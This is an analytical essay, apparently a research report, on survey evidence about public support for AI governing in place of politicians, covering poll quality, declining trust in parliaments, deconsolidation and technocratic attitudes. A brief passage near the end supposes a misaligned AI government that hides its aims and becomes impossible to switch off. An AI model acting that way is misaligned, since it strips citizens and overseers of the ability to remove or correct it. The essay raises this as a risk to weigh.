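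The Rasmussen poll also has signs of careless answering. Rasmussen Reports says it calls randomly selected phone numbers and uses an online panel to reach people without landlines, who presumably include most voters under 40. In its demographic tables, 24% of those who strongly approved of Trump said they had voted for Kamala Harris a year earlier, compared with 15% of those who somewhat approved. Some Harris voters may have changed their minds, but one would expect them to be more common among those who only somewhat approved. The 24% is almost 90 people, or 6% of the sample.

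"Strongly approve" is the first answer in the published list, and Harris is the first candidate named in the question. Mercer found that careless respondents favour answers near the top. The first answer is "strongly support" in the question about AI, "very important" in the one about religion and "very conservative" in the one about ideology. If respondents saw the answers in the published order, some of the high support for AI among Trump's strongest admirers, the very religious and conservatives might come from people who kept choosing the first answer.

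People who said yes to unrelated questions were more likely to support AI control of policy. Support was 59% among those who had met someone through a dating app or website in the past year and 33% among those who hadn't. It was 57% among current students and 35% among everyone else. Dating app users may be more comfortable with technology. But youth can't fully explain the students' 57%, because support didn't exceed 53% in any age group.

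Pollsters can screen out some careless respondents, but the usual checks are weak. Kennedy and colleagues found that 84% of bogus respondents passed a standard attention check that told them to choose "Silver". Mercer's trap questions worked better, cutting the share of respondents who said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions from 7% to 1%. Even with the trap questions, adults under 30 remained seven points more likely to reject legal status for undocumented immigrants when that answer came first.

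### What carelessness leaves unexplained

If 15% of the Rasmussen respondents were careless and 70% of those said yes, true support among the rest would be about 36%, not 41%. For true support to be as low as 20%, about 42% of the sample would have to be careless, more than twice the share that failed Mercer's trap questions. Carelessness therefore probably added several points but does not account for most of the total. The error could be larger, since the opt-in poll of December 2023 overstated young adults' opposition to abortion by 25 points. The correction also does not remove the effect of the preamble, because careful respondents read it too.

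Careless answers explain the differences between countries even less well. In 2021, 31% of Britons and 66% of Spaniards supported giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm. If true support were 31% in both countries and no Briton had answered carelessly, nine in ten Spaniards would have had to answer carelessly to produce the gap.

Differences between age groups are less certain. Careless respondents often claim to be young, perhaps because researchers want young people and admit them to more surveys. False ages may have widened the gap in the Rasmussen poll between those aged 25 to 29 (53%) and those aged 35 to 39 (27%). On the same assumptions, careless respondents would account for the whole gap only if they made up 60% of the younger group. Young people are probably more open to the idea, but a random sample could show a much smaller difference.

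Even a flawed question can measure change if pollsters repeat it. The share of Europeans who wanted governments to support the growth of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon fell from 46% in 2020 to 34% in 2021, according to IE University. Any bias in the wording affected both rounds, so it can't easily explain the fall. The comparison works only if the wording stays the same and the share of careless respondents doesn't change much. Dreksler and colleagues found a lack of high-quality studies that track opinion on AI this way.

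### A better question

A good survey would first ask whether parliament should have fewer members, so that people could answer that separately. It would then ask, "How should your country make its national laws?" and offer these answers:

1. Elected representatives decide without AI.
2. Elected representatives decide after hearing an AI's advice.
3. An AI decides, but elected representatives can cancel its laws.
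4. An AI decides and representatives can't cancel its laws, but voters can remove it.
5. An AI decides, and nobody can remove it.
6. I haven't thought about this enough to say.

Half of the respondents would see the first five answer options in reverse order. The pollster would recruit people at random, as Pew does, and include a few trap questions to estimate how many answers were careless. A random half could also read the sentence about unhappy Americans before answering, and the difference in support between that half and the rest would show how much the sentence adds.

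Everyone who chose an AI would then read a description of a law they had opposed earlier in the survey, and say whether the AI should still decide even if it passed that law.

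## Distrust of politicians and support for democracy

Voters who tell a pollster that they are fed up with politics can mean different things. One thinks the prime minister is incompetent and would be satisfied with a new one. Another thinks parliament is rotten whoever sits in it, and might be satisfied with new rules on elections or donations. A third thinks elections are a mistake, and only this voter has a reason to want a government that nobody elects.

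The political scientist David Easton distinguished between specific and diffuse support. Specific support is approval of the people in office and what they do. Diffuse support is attachment to the system of government itself, which can outlast a long run of bad governments. A democracy can work well with low specific support because voters can remove unpopular leaders in elections, but low diffuse support can put elections at risk. Trust in an institution such as parliament lies between the two. People who distrust parliament often object to more than the current government, but they may still think a country should have an elected parliament.

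The argument for deliberate support of AI rule has five premises. The first requires only distrust of political institutions, but the second, that some people want an alternative to elected politicians, requires a loss of diffuse support.

### Which institutions lost trust

The broadest evidence on trust comes from a study by the political scientist Viktor Valgarðsson and his co-authors, summarised in the University of Southampton's *Democracy in crisis* (2025). They combined 3,377 surveys conducted in 143 countries between 1958 and 2019. Because the surveys offered different answer options, they reduced each answer to trust or no trust. For the worldwide trend, they used only the 89 countries that were democracies for most of the period covered.

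Between 1990 and 2019, the share of people who trusted their parliament fell by an estimated 8.4 percentage points, and trust in government fell by about 7.3 points. Trust in the police rose by about 12.5 points and trust in the civil service by about 5, while trust in the courts had no clear trend. A second method gives a larger fall for parliament, from 52.5% to 34.5%, but countries with many surveys can dominate its results. The smaller estimate is probably a better guide to the typical democracy.

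Trust in parliament fell in about 36 democracies, including the United States, France, Italy, Spain, Brazil, Australia and South Korea, and rose in only six: Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, New Zealand and Ecuador. Most of the other countries had no clear trend. In much of southern Europe, trust fell suddenly around the 2008 financial crisis. In several Latin American countries, it grew until the early 2010s and then collapsed. Trust in the courts and police has also fallen in some countries. *Trust in politics is in long-term decline around the world*, an article by the researchers in The News Minute, reports falling trust in the legal system in many countries of eastern Europe and Latin America, and more recently in the US.

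People have mostly lost trust in the bodies they elect rather than in the state as a whole. This could help an unelected ruler, since people can trust a police force they didn't elect, and the researchers worry that an autocrat could exploit this difference. But someone who trusts the police more than parliament may simply want a parliament that does its job. One of the researchers, Will Jennings, told the University of Southampton that because people still strongly support democratic ideals, the remedy may be "more democratic governance, rather than less".

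Distrust can also affect politics without growing. The political scientist Larry Bartels told Salon (2023) that distrust of politicians is one of several attitudes that predict support for right-wing populist parties in Europe, and that these attitudes had not changed overall in the countries he studied. Distrust could still have fallen in Spain and risen in Sweden, since the two changes would partly cancel out in a European total. Bartels compares the attitudes to a reservoir. If he is right, populists could gain votes by drawing on existing distrust, and a campaign for AI rule might do the same.

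### The deconsolidation thesis

Political scientists call a democracy consolidated when nearly everyone accepts it as the only legitimate way to govern, and many assumed that a rich democracy, once consolidated, would stay that way. Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk challenged this assumption in *The Democratic Disconnect* (2016), arguing that citizens in North America and western Europe had lost faith in democracy itself as well as in their leaders. In Easton's terms, they claimed that the loss had spread from specific to diffuse support.

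Their best-known evidence comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people to rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to them to live in a democracy. Among Americans, 72% of those born before the Second World War chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980. In the Netherlands the shares were 55% and about a third.

People had also become more open to other systems of government. The share of Americans who thought it would be good to have "a strong leader" who does not have to "bother with parliament and elections" rose from 24% in 1995 to 32% in 2011. Support for army rule rose from one in sixteen to one in six. In the 1990s, poorer people had been the most likely to favour army rule, but richer people had since overtaken them in almost every region. Among Americans with high incomes, support rose from 5% to 16%. Disaffection is therefore not limited to people who have done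 badly in the economy.

Six months later, *The Signs of Deconsolidation* (Foa and Mounk, 2017) defined a democracy as deconsolidating when a sizable minority stops believing in democratic values, becomes attracted to authoritarian alternatives and starts to vote for parties that reject the basic rules. Foa and Mounk proposed using these signs as an early warning. In Venezuela in 1995, when most scholars still considered the country a stable democracy, 22.5% of people said they preferred authoritarian government and another 13.9% were indifferent. Hugo Chávez won the presidency three years later, and the country gradually lost its free press and independent courts.

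### Counting only the top score

The *Journal of Democracy*, which had published both articles, put three critiques and a reply online in 2017. In *Online Exchange on "Democratic Deconsolidation"*, Erik Voeten (2017) pointed out that the 72% and 30% figures count only people who chose 10, so they treat someone who chose 9 the same as someone who chose 1. Foa and Mounk had also described a score of 10 as calling democracy "essential", a word the survey question did not contain.

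Counting only top scores can greatly affect the result. If every older person chose 10 and every younger person chose 9, a chart of top scores would show a fall from 100% to zero, even though both groups would value democracy highly. Voeten had already argued, when the chart spread through the press, that it exaggerated the generation gap, as he recalls in The Monkey Cage's *No, people really aren't turning away from democracy* (2016).

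In the same exchange, Pippa Norris (2017) compared the average scores of people born in different decades in 24 prosperous democracies. Averages take every score into account, while a count of tens ignores differences among the lower scores. In 18 of the countries, later generations gave significantly less importance to living in a democracy. Approval of democracy as a way to govern the country was significantly lower among later generations in 12, including the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. There was no such decline in France, Germany, Italy or Spain. The generation gap therefore exists in many countries, but it is much narrower than the original chart made it look.

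Amy Alexander and Christian Welzel (2017) measured support for democracy in seven democratic countries. On their measure, support was 79% among people born before 1930 and 74% among those born after 1980. Overall support fell from 81% to 77% between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Year of birth accounted for only 0.9% of the variation in support between individuals, so it is a very poor predictor of how much someone supports democracy.

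Voeten also tracked how people's views changed over time on whether democracy, a strong leader, army rule or rule by experts is a good way to govern. He compared each country only with its own past, so that changes in which countries were surveyed couldn't create a false trend. In consolidated democracies, support for all four stayed flat for two decades. In the developed democracies that he considered less secure, such as Mexico and Turkey, acceptance of a strong leader and of army rule rose by about 0.01 points a year on a four-point scale, or about 0.2 points over twenty years.

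This seems to contradict Foa and Mounk, who reported that support for a strong leader had risen markedly in most countries surveyed. The results differ partly because Foa and Mounk compared every country in both rounds of the survey, including Russia and Turkey, while Voeten's flat trend is for long-established democracies. An increase in Russia is not evidence that the Dutch are losing interest in elections.

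### Youth, generation or the times

Even a real gap between young and old can mean different things. People might become more attached to democracy as they age (an age effect). A new generation might be less attached and stay that way for life (a cohort effect). Or events might make people of all ages more critical at once (a period effect). Statistics alone can't fully separate the three, because a person's birth year plus their age equals the year of the survey.

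Foa and Mounk's American figures show the problem well. In 1995, 16% of young Americans said that democracy was a bad way to run the country. By the later survey, the figure for that same generation, now in early middle age, was about 20%, and the figure for the new generation of young people was 24%. Foa and Mounk concluded that this was a cohort effect. But two quite different explanations produce exactly these numbers:

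| | Young in 1995 | Same generation later | Young in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 16% | 20% | 24% |
| Everyone becomes 8 points more critical, but people become 4 points less critical as they age | 16% | 16 + 8 − 4 = 20% | 16 + 8 = 24% |
| Everyone becomes 4 points more critical, and the new generation is another 4 points more critical for life | 16% | 16 + 4 = 20% | 16 + 4 + 4 = 24% |

If the first explanation is right, the young Americans of 2011 will become more supportive of democracy as they get older, unless something else turns them against it. If the second is right, they will remain sceptical, and the country as a whole will become more sceptical as they replace older voters. Whichever is right, Americans of all ages became more critical of democracy between the two surveys.

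The critics favoured something like the first explanation. Norris found that young Americans were already more negative about democracy than their elders in 1995 and 1999. Voeten compared people under 35 across survey rounds and found that in most countries those surveyed in the 2010s held much the same views as those surveyed in the mid-1990s. The US was the main exception, but he warned against drawing strong conclusions from it. Only 19 Americans under 35 in the 2011 survey said that army rule would be "very good".

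Foa and Mounk (2017) replied that Norris's own chart supported them, because young Americans in 2011 were more critical of democracy than young Americans had been in 1995. They added that in most countries, including the UK, Germany and Poland, criticism of democracy had grown faster among people under 25 than among those over 65. This is a fair answer to the claim that nothing had changed, but it doesn't show that the new attitudes will last. It also compares only the first and last survey in each country, so an unusual year at either end could distort the result.

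Ronald Inglehart, another political scientist who had worked on the survey for decades, took a middle position in *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (Inglehart, 2016). He agreed that public faith in democracy had eroded, but attributed much of the erosion to events in the US. The figures above fit an American period effect at least as well as a lasting generational change. A period effect would fade if American politics improved.

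More relevant to AI rule, Voeten also finds that the share of Americans with "hardly any" confidence in Congress has risen sharply since 2003, and that older people have lost the most confidence. By the end of his data, they were almost 20 points more likely than the young to have hardly any. Yet older Americans also valued democracy more than the young, who were more open to doing without it. Voeten acknowledges that young people may just have been paying less attention. But if distrust of institutions were the main reason people turned against democracy, the young should have distrusted Congress more than older people did.

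### What supporters of democracy support

Alexander and Welzel objected that total support for democracy hides a change in who the supporters are. They classed supporters as liberal or illiberal by whether they tolerate divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Total support was almost the same in the oldest generation (61%) and the youngest (60%), but illiberal supporters made up 36% of the oldest generation and 15% of the youngest, while liberal supporters made up 25% and 45%.

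To justify using views on divorce to measure commitment to democracy, the two researchers compare 69 countries. In countries with more liberal supporters, more people define democracy by free elections, equal rights and civil liberties, and fewer define it by obedience to rulers or military government. This relationship between countries needn't hold for individuals, however. A generation can be more tolerant in private life and still care less about free elections. Foa and Mounk found that 26% of American millennials thought it unimportant in a democracy that people choose their leaders in free elections, compared with 14% of baby boomers and 10% of people born between the wars.

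The second attitude is the relevant one for AI rule. An AI government could in principle protect every private freedom that liberal supporters value without ever holding an election. Someone who thinks of democracy mainly as a set of personal rights might not see why the loss of elections mattered until the AI withdrew one of those rights.

*Is the American Public Really Turning Away from Democracy?*, by the political scientist Amel Ahmed, makes a related criticism of more recent research on the US. She argues that scholars have defined and measured polarization with great care but democracy with much less, so they lump together very different violations of democracy. Two people who both say they support democracy may disagree about what a government would have to do to end it.

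### How much erosion is dangerous

Foa and Mounk's main reply was that their critics had used the wrong standard. They argued that the prevailing theory implied citizens wouldn't turn away from democracy in any country where it was consolidated, so if they were doing so in half of the countries, including the US and Britain, the theory needed revising. They are right that a few clear cases would be enough to refute a universal rule. But Norris had found differences between generations in half of the countries, which is weaker evidence than a decline over time, because young people in some of those countries may change their minds as they get older.

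They also wrote that countries where more than 20% of people call democracy a bad system have historically been highly susceptible to authoritarian movements. In Russia the figure was 43% in 1995, four years before Vladimir Putin came to power, and in Pakistan it was 32% in 1997, two years before a military coup.

These examples only weakly support a threshold. Foa and Mounk chose them knowing what had happened next, and they did not report how many countries passed 20% and stayed democratic. Belarus, another of their examples, took part in the survey two years after electing the man who became its dictator, so the result could hardly have served as a warning. Poland, their main European case of backsliding in 2017, was below the threshold in 2012, when 16.6% of Poles called democracy a bad system. Three years later, Poland elected the government that moved against the constitutional court.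 Foa and Mounk also cautioned that the same level of discontent might not do the same damage in France or the US, which have longer democratic traditions.

Their evidence on satisfaction is more solid. In 2000, majorities in every western European country except Italy were satisfied with how democracy worked there. By 2016, majorities were dissatisfied in Italy, Greece, Portugal and Spain, and a 2010 survey had found the same in the US. Norris, using the same European series, emphasised that people in northern Europe had stayed satisfied for four decades. Both descriptions are accurate. The later studies that Valgarðsson and his co-authors review mostly find that satisfaction rises and falls with no overall trend, and that it fell in some countries after the 2008 crisis. This suggests that satisfaction depends a good deal on the economy.

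People can be dissatisfied with how democracy works and still want to keep it. A Spaniard who was angry about corruption and austerity in 2012 had good reason to be dissatisfied, but might have wanted more referendums or stronger courts. To find out whether people would accept a ruler they can't vote out, pollsters have to ask them that directly.

### A leader who need not bother with parliament

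The question about a strong leader comes closest, and supporters of the deconsolidation thesis rely on it heavily. But like the question about giving parliamentary seats to an algorithm, it combines several proposals. Respondents have to give one answer about a leader who is strong, free of parliament and free of elections. An American tired of deadlock in Congress might well want a president who can act without Congress, and still expect to vote on that president four years later.

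In Venezuela, far more people wanted a strongman than preferred authoritarian government. In the 1995 survey, 81.3% of Venezuelans said they would welcome a strongman, but only 22.5% preferred authoritarian government and 13.9% were indifferent between it and democracy. Even if everyone in those two groups wanted a strongman, another 44.9% of Venezuelans wanted one without giving either answer. They may have been naive about what a strongman would do, but they weren't asking for a ruler they could never remove.

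People who approve of the alternatives often approve of democracy too. Voeten found that in most western democracies more than 90% of people call democracy a good system. In a country where 90% approve of democracy and 30% approve of a strong leader, at least 20% must approve of both. Some of those people haven't thought it through, and others probably imagine a strong leader who is elected.

Surveys of this kind might also miss people who would give democracy up. In *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), an interview for the podcast Democracy Paradox, the political scientist Milan Svolik said that "we are badly mismeasuring" how much people care about democracy. His experiments address why citizens who say they strongly support democracy sometimes vote for politicians who undermine it. They may value democracy but value other things more, such as lower taxes or keeping the other party out. Such voters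 would not tell a pollster that democracy is bad, but they might still vote for a party that hands power to an AI if they liked the rest of its programme.

Whether voters in Europe have turned against democracy is still disputed. In *The 'democracy falling' narrative*, Puranen, Brunkert and colleagues (2025) examined the idea that growing illiberalism among voters in established democracies explains the rise of the populist right. They argue that scholars state the assumptions behind this idea more often than they test them, and count the idea among stereotypes about the EU that need debunking.

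Less is known about the youngest adults. The World Values Survey data that both sides relied on for attitudes to democracy end in 2014, and the latest American interviews took place in 2011. Anyone under 30 in the 2025 Rasmussen poll, in which 41% of young likely voters supported giving an AI control of most policy, was a teenager or a child in 2011. A later European survey gave some cause for concern. Foa and Mounk reported that in a 2017 YouGov survey of people aged 16 to 26 in seven countries, fewer than half of those in France, Italy and Poland agreed that democracy is the best form of government, compared with about three in five in Germany. Around 2000, large majorities of young Europeans had agreed with a similar statement, but it began with the concession that "democracy may have its problems", which makes it easier for a critic to agree.

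The 32% of Americans who wanted a strong leader in 2011 and the 41% who would put an AI in charge of policy would both accept a government with weaker checks on it, but that may be all they have in common. A strong leader is a politician with fewer limits, so wanting one is close to the opposite of wanting to take power away from politicians.

### What the first two premises can rest on

The first premise is well supported if it refers to parliaments and governments. Trust in parliament has fallen over three decades in about 36 democracies, including some large and influential ones. This finding comes from random samples and holds under several methods. The decline has not occurred in every country, and it doesn't extend to the state as a whole.

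A minority of people support alternatives to democracy. In the US in 2011, about a third approved of a leader unconstrained by parliament and elections, one in six approved of army rule, and about a quarter of young people called democracy a bad system. All three figures had risen since 1995. In most of western Europe, support for such alternatives was fairly stable, and more than nine in ten people in most countries still approved of democracy. Many people who approve of a strong leader also approve of democracy, so the share who would give up elections is probably smaller than the share who approve of such a leader.

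The weakest part of the argument is the connection between its two premises. The argument depends on people wanting an alternative to elected politicians because they distrust existing institutions. But within one country, trust in parliament can fall among some people while interest in alternatives grows among others. In the US, the age groups that had lost the most confidence in Congress were not the ones most open to replacing democracy.

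People who want an alternative to democracy also disagree about which one. In Voeten's data, government by experts was the most popular alternative, ahead of rule by a strong leader or the army. Army rule had almost no support in most western countries.

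## The wish for government without politics

Government by experts looks most like AI rule among the alternatives to democracy that people favour in surveys. Both would give power on the basis of knowledge rather than elections. Some people who approve of government by experts want the most knowledgeable people to decide, while others mainly want politicians to stop arguing and get on with the job. Populists are at least as angry with politicians, but they want the public's will to prevail.

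### Stealth democracy

*Stealth Democracy* (2002), by the political scientists Hibbing and Theiss-Morse, argues that most Americans don't want to make political decisions or even follow them closely. Many commentators assume that Americans dislike their government because they want more say in it. Drawing on a 1998 national survey and group discussions around the country, the book concludes that people dislike seeing those in power benefit themselves even more than they dislike politics. It argues that they ask for more control mainly to prevent this, and would gladly leave decisions to someone with nothing to gain.

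The term "stealth democracy" comes from stealth bombers, which are hard to spot on radar although everyone knows they exist. In a stealth democracy, elections and other checks would still exist, but most people could ignore them most of the time.

*The Perils of Voice and The Desire for Stealth Democracy* (Theiss-Morse, 2002) reports that 86% of respondents in 1998 thought the country would be better served if politicians would "stop talking and just take action on important problems", and 60% agreed that compromise is "really just selling out on one's principles". A third statement favoured government by elites. Of all respondents, 93.5% agreed with at least one of the three statements and 76% with at least two, so the agreement rates for the three must add up to at least 169.5%. The first two add up to 146%, which means at least 23.5% of respondents favoured government by elites.

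These figures are probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements and few would defend officials who talk instead of acting. Hibbing and several colleagues later developed a longer set of 21 questions about how people want government to work, and tested it in the United States. In Europe, researchers have classed a quarter to a third of Finns, and more than a third of Spaniards and Britons, as stealth democrats, according to *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2023).

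People dislike political argument partly because they think everyone already agrees. In the 1998 survey, 80% believed that Americans broadly agreed on the country's most important problem, yet only 6.5% named crime, the most common answer. If everyone did agree, there would be little to debate, and a machine could carry out what they wanted. But people who all want less crime can still disagree about whether to hire more police or open more youth clubs, and an AI would have to side with some of them against the others.

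People's reactions to a decision also depend on whether they think the decision-maker is selfish. Theiss-Morse describes research by the psychologist Tom Tyler and his colleagues in an Illinois traffic and misdemeanour court. Defendants who felt they had been able to put their case were more willing to accept the judge's decision, even when it went against them. She and Hibbing then ran an experiment with a self-interested decision-maker. People who had told this person what they wanted were more upset by the result than people who had had no say. An AI that people believed to be neutral might get the same acceptance as the judge, at least if it let them put their case.

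Hibbing and Theiss-Morse also point to the months after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trust in government rose to its highest level in forty years, although power had moved from Congress towards the president and the military. They take this as a sign that people like a government that acts without visible squabbling. But they accept that patriotism was the main cause, and patriotism would have raised approval whoever held power.

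### Technocrats and populists

People with technocratic attitudes want experts to decide policy. Bertsou and Caramani (2020), in *People Haven’t Had Enough of Experts*, measured these attitudes in nine European democracies by asking about three things:

- Expertise: "The problems facing my country require experts to solve them."
- Elitism: "Ordinary people don't know what policies are good for them."
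- Anti-politics: "Politicians spend all their time seeking re-election instead of fixing problems."

They then used latent class analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers. About 12% of people had a technocratic pattern, but the share was between 13% and 20% in southern and eastern Europe.

The numbers are much larger when people are asked a single question. In 2015, 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians thought it good to have unelected experts take decisions, according to the London School of Economics' blog (LSE, 2016). Many of them presumably respect experts without thinking that ordinary people don't know what is good for them.

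In December 2020, during the pandemic, the researchers repeated the questions in seven western European countries, Australia and the United States. *The ideological profile of the technocratic citizen* (Bertsou, Caramani and Koedam, 2026) compares technocrats with populists and with "party-democratic" citizens, who are fairly content with government by political parties. The table shows each group's average scores on a scale from 1 to 7, taken from the paper's appendix.

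| Group | Share of sample | Expertise | Anti-politics | Elitism | Populism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technocratic | 16.3% | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Populist | 14.1% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| Party-democratic | 15.3% | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Everyone | 100% | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

Technocrats are no more hostile to politics than the average person. They trust political institutions more than populists do, though less than party-democratic citizens. If distrust of politicians drew people to government by experts, one would expect technocrats to be more hostile and less trusting than they are.

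Populists believe that politics should carry out the will of ordinary people, which a self-serving elite ignores. One statement on the populism scale was "The people, not the politicians, should make our most important policy decisions." Technocrats and populists both tend to think that there is a right answer for the whole country and that parties get in the way of it. They disagree about who knows the answer, yet populists want expertise in politics just as much as technocrats do. The University of St. Gallen's *Technocratic attitudes in Europe and the US* (2025) suggests that the two groups may want different experts. For example, a populist might distrust a central banker but trust a businessman who promises to cut waste.

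Estimates of the technocratic group's size depend on the method as well as on people's views. Bertsou and colleagues put the group at 22.6% in Greece, while a University of St. Gallen analysis that included Poland and Romania put it at 19.5% for the same month. According to the university's summary, the group had grown moderately since 2017 in every country studied.

People who want policy without ideology can still have ideological views of their own. Bertsou and colleagues found that technocratic citizens were more left-wing on economic questions than party-democratic citizens. If an impartial expert concluded that the government should cut welfare, many technocratic citizens might doubt the expert's impartiality, and they could have the same doubts about an AI.

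### Who would let an AI replace politicians

König tested directly whether people's ideas of democracy predict their support for AI. He surveyed 1,115 German adults from an online panel about six uses of AI, from routine office work to making decisions in place of politicians and standing for election. On a scale from 1 to 5, only routine office work scored above the midpoint on average. For the two uses in which AI would replace politicians, only 10% of respondents gave a score of 3 or higher, and some of those were neutral. All respondents had first read a short text about AI assisting or replacing professionals, which if anything should have raised support.

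He also asked how much respondents agreed with five ideas of what democracy should be. The table shows how agreement with each was related to support for replacing politicians with AI.

| Idea of democracy | What it involves | Support for AI replacing politicians |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal-democratic | Different views compete, and people can keep challenging decisions | Lower |
| Populist | Politics carries out the one true will of the people | Lower |
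| Technocratic | Experts find the best policy | No clear link |
| Post-democratic | Citizens leave politicians alone to govern | Higher |
| Majoritarian-relativist | All opinions are equally valid, and politics gives people what they currently want | Higher |

König concludes that people who are more receptive to rule by AI accept whatever works, as long as it gives citizens what they want. They judge government by its results. People who want experts in charge do too, but they were no more receptive than anyone else. König's explanation is that they have human experts in mind.

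*Democracy by algorithm* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) describes König's sceptics as people who favour liberal-democratic or participatory government. However, his questions on liberal-democratic government were about pluralism and the freedom to contest decisions, and someone can value both without going to public meetings.

Political discontent made little difference to support for AI in government. People who were dissatisfied with how democracy works were somewhat more willing to let AI replace politicians. Low trust in institutions was similarly linked to this willingness only when König left out his other measures of discontent. People's ideas of democracy helped predict support only for replacing politicians. General optimism about AI was by far the best predictor of support for AI that does office work or advises on decisions.

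These results come from a single survey in Germany, which had the smallest technocratic group of the nine countries in the 2020 study, at 6.5%. König's measures, including age, education and optimism about AI, together explained only about 16% of the variation in support for replacing politicians. The technocratic result is also slightly fragile, because one of the three questions behind it did have a weak positive link when König used it alone. The study would be worth repeating in Greece or Poland, where technocrats are more common.

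### Three voters

Suppose three voters are fed up with their parliament. Anna wants experts to govern, Boris wants a strong leader and Clara wants referendums. A new party proposes that an AI make the country's laws and that voters be able to dismiss the AI every four years.

König's study suggests that people like Anna are no keener on rule by AI than others, even though they have the best reason to support it. If Anna cares only about who knows most, she should prefer an AI that knows more than any economist. But she may value experts partly because they can explain themselves to other experts and lose their reputation when they are wrong. She would probably be happier with economists who use AI.

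Boris wants one person to be able to act, and an AI that made the laws could frustrate that person as much as parliament does. He would probably reject such an AI unless his leader backed or controlled it. König didn't ask about strong leaders, but the Rasmussen poll of young American voters offers a hint. Those who strongly approved of Donald Trump were unusually willing to give an AI control of most policy, though careless answers may explain some of that.

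Clara's answer depends on why she wants referendums. If she believes the people have a common will that only they can express, she will probably reject the AI, as König's populists tended to. If she just wants laws to match public opinion, she might accept an AI that asks everyone's opinion each week and acts on the answers. If Hibbing and Theiss-Morse are right, many people in her position don't want to vote on forty laws a year, but support referendums because they think politicians look after themselves. An AI with no salary and no relatives to hire might seem to solve that problem.

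The easiest person to persuade may be a fourth voter, Dan, who changes the channel whenever the news turns to politics. He is close to König's post-democratic type, and would let almost anyone govern as long as they left him alone. But he is the least likely to campaign for AI rule, or even to vote for it. The people most willing to accept AI rule may therefore do little to bring it about, which is a problem for the argument's fourth premise, that people would act to give an AI real authority.

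### Selfless humans, or selfless machines

One objection is that people who want disinterested rulers want disinterested humans, whom others can watch. Nobody who answered the 1998 survey was offered an AI. Theiss-Morse also describes the officials people want in very human terms. They would understand ordinary people's problems because they were ordinary people themselves and spent time among them, and they would take the rare request from a citizen seriously. König's finding that a wish for expert government didn't carry over to AI also supports the objection.

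The objection is strong against an AI that nobody can remove, because people would lose the ability to hold the government to account. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse found that people want that ability in case they ever feel the need for it, even if they have no plans to use it.

The objection is weaker against an AI that voters can dismiss, because stealth democrats want something close to a power of dismissal that they rarely have to use. Theiss-Morse expects people to be "surprisingly open to empowering any elite they believe will not be particularly selfish". Anyone who believes that machines are impartial could see an AI that way. Some people might even believe that it understands ordinary people, since about half of the participants in the Global Dialogues trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests. A survey could test the objection by describing a panel of selfless people to half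 of the respondents and a selfless AI with the same powers to the other half. If the panel received much more support, the objection would be right.

Even if people accepted such an AI, someone would still have to watch it. Citizens who prefer to ignore politics depend on journalists, auditors and opposition parties to tell them when something is wrong. These watchers know to check human officials for bribes and jobs given to relatives. A misaligned AI might leave no such evidence, because it wouldn't need money to pursue its aims. If the AI gradually became impossible to switch off, people who had paid no attention for ten years might not find out until they tried to vote to remove it.

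## Whether distrust makes people prefer AI

Several people who ran surveys on AI rule attributed the support they found to distrust of politicians. Their explanation, called the substitution hypothesis, is that losing trust in politicians causes more people to want AI instead.

The rival hypothesis, trust transfer, is that people trust a government's AI about as much as they trust the government. The government chooses the system, the data and what counts as a good result. Someone who thinks ministers are dishonest or incompetent therefore has little reason to expect better from an AI system those ministers chose.

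The two hypotheses seem to make opposite predictions. If substitution is right, AI should be most popular among people who trust the government least, whereas transfer implies that it should be least popular among them. Under transfer, a collapse of trust in politicians would also reduce support for government AI.

### Trust that carries over to AI

In November 2024, Pickering and colleagues asked members of online panels in the UK and Japan how much they supported two uses of AI in politics: AI helping members of parliament make better decisions, and AI or robots making decisions "for politicians". Respondents rated each from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). The analysis covered 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, and left out anyone who answered "don't know".

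Nearly four in five Britons gave the lowest possible score to AI that takes decisions, and almost half gave it to AI that assists. The Japanese were less hostile, but their average scores were also below the midpoint of 3.

The researchers then compared people of the same age, sex, education and political leaning who differed in how much they trusted the government, on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much support changed with each extra point of trust.

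| | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Average support for AI that assists | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| Change per point of trust | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Same, among people with similar views of AI | +0.05 | +0.06 |
| Average support for AI that decides | 1.40 | 2.21 |
| Change per point of trust | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.05 |
| Same, among people with similar views of AI | −0.01 (not significant) | +0.03 |

In both countries, people who trusted the government more also supported AI that assists more, as trust transfer would predict. The most trusting Britons were six points above the least trusting on the trust scale, so their support would be about 0.6 points higher. For AI that decides, this pattern appears only in Japan, where the same comparison gives a difference of 0.3. The British result is hard to interpret because so many people chose the lowest support score that there was little variation for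 trust to explain. People who distrusted the government did not show significantly more support for AI in either country, contrary to what substitution would predict.

Trust also mattered less than people's opinions of AI. Among Britons who were otherwise alike, those who agreed most strongly that AI has many benefits scored about 1.4 points higher on assistance than those who disagreed most strongly.

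A much larger survey also found that people who trusted their government tended to be more optimistic about its use of AI. In 2025, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked people whether they were confident that government agencies using AI would achieve six things, including lower costs, fair treatment and human oversight of critical decisions. According to the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), 35% were confident of none of the six and 22% were confident of five or six.

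However, countries with high trust were not necessarily more optimistic. In Norway, one of the few democracies where trust in parliament has risen, over 40% of people expressed low confidence in government AI. *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, a study of Norwegians, found generally positive attitudes and attributed them partly to high trust in government. Norwegians who trust their government may well be keener on its AI than those who don't.

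Trust doesn't explain the gap between age groups either. In the OECD survey, 24% of people under 30 weren't confident of any of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. Yet older people trusted their national government slightly more.

Trust in government may carry over to the AI it uses partly because most people know very little about any particular government AI system, so they judge it by what they already think of governments and computers. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and concluded that trust in institutions can substitute for confidence in the AI itself.

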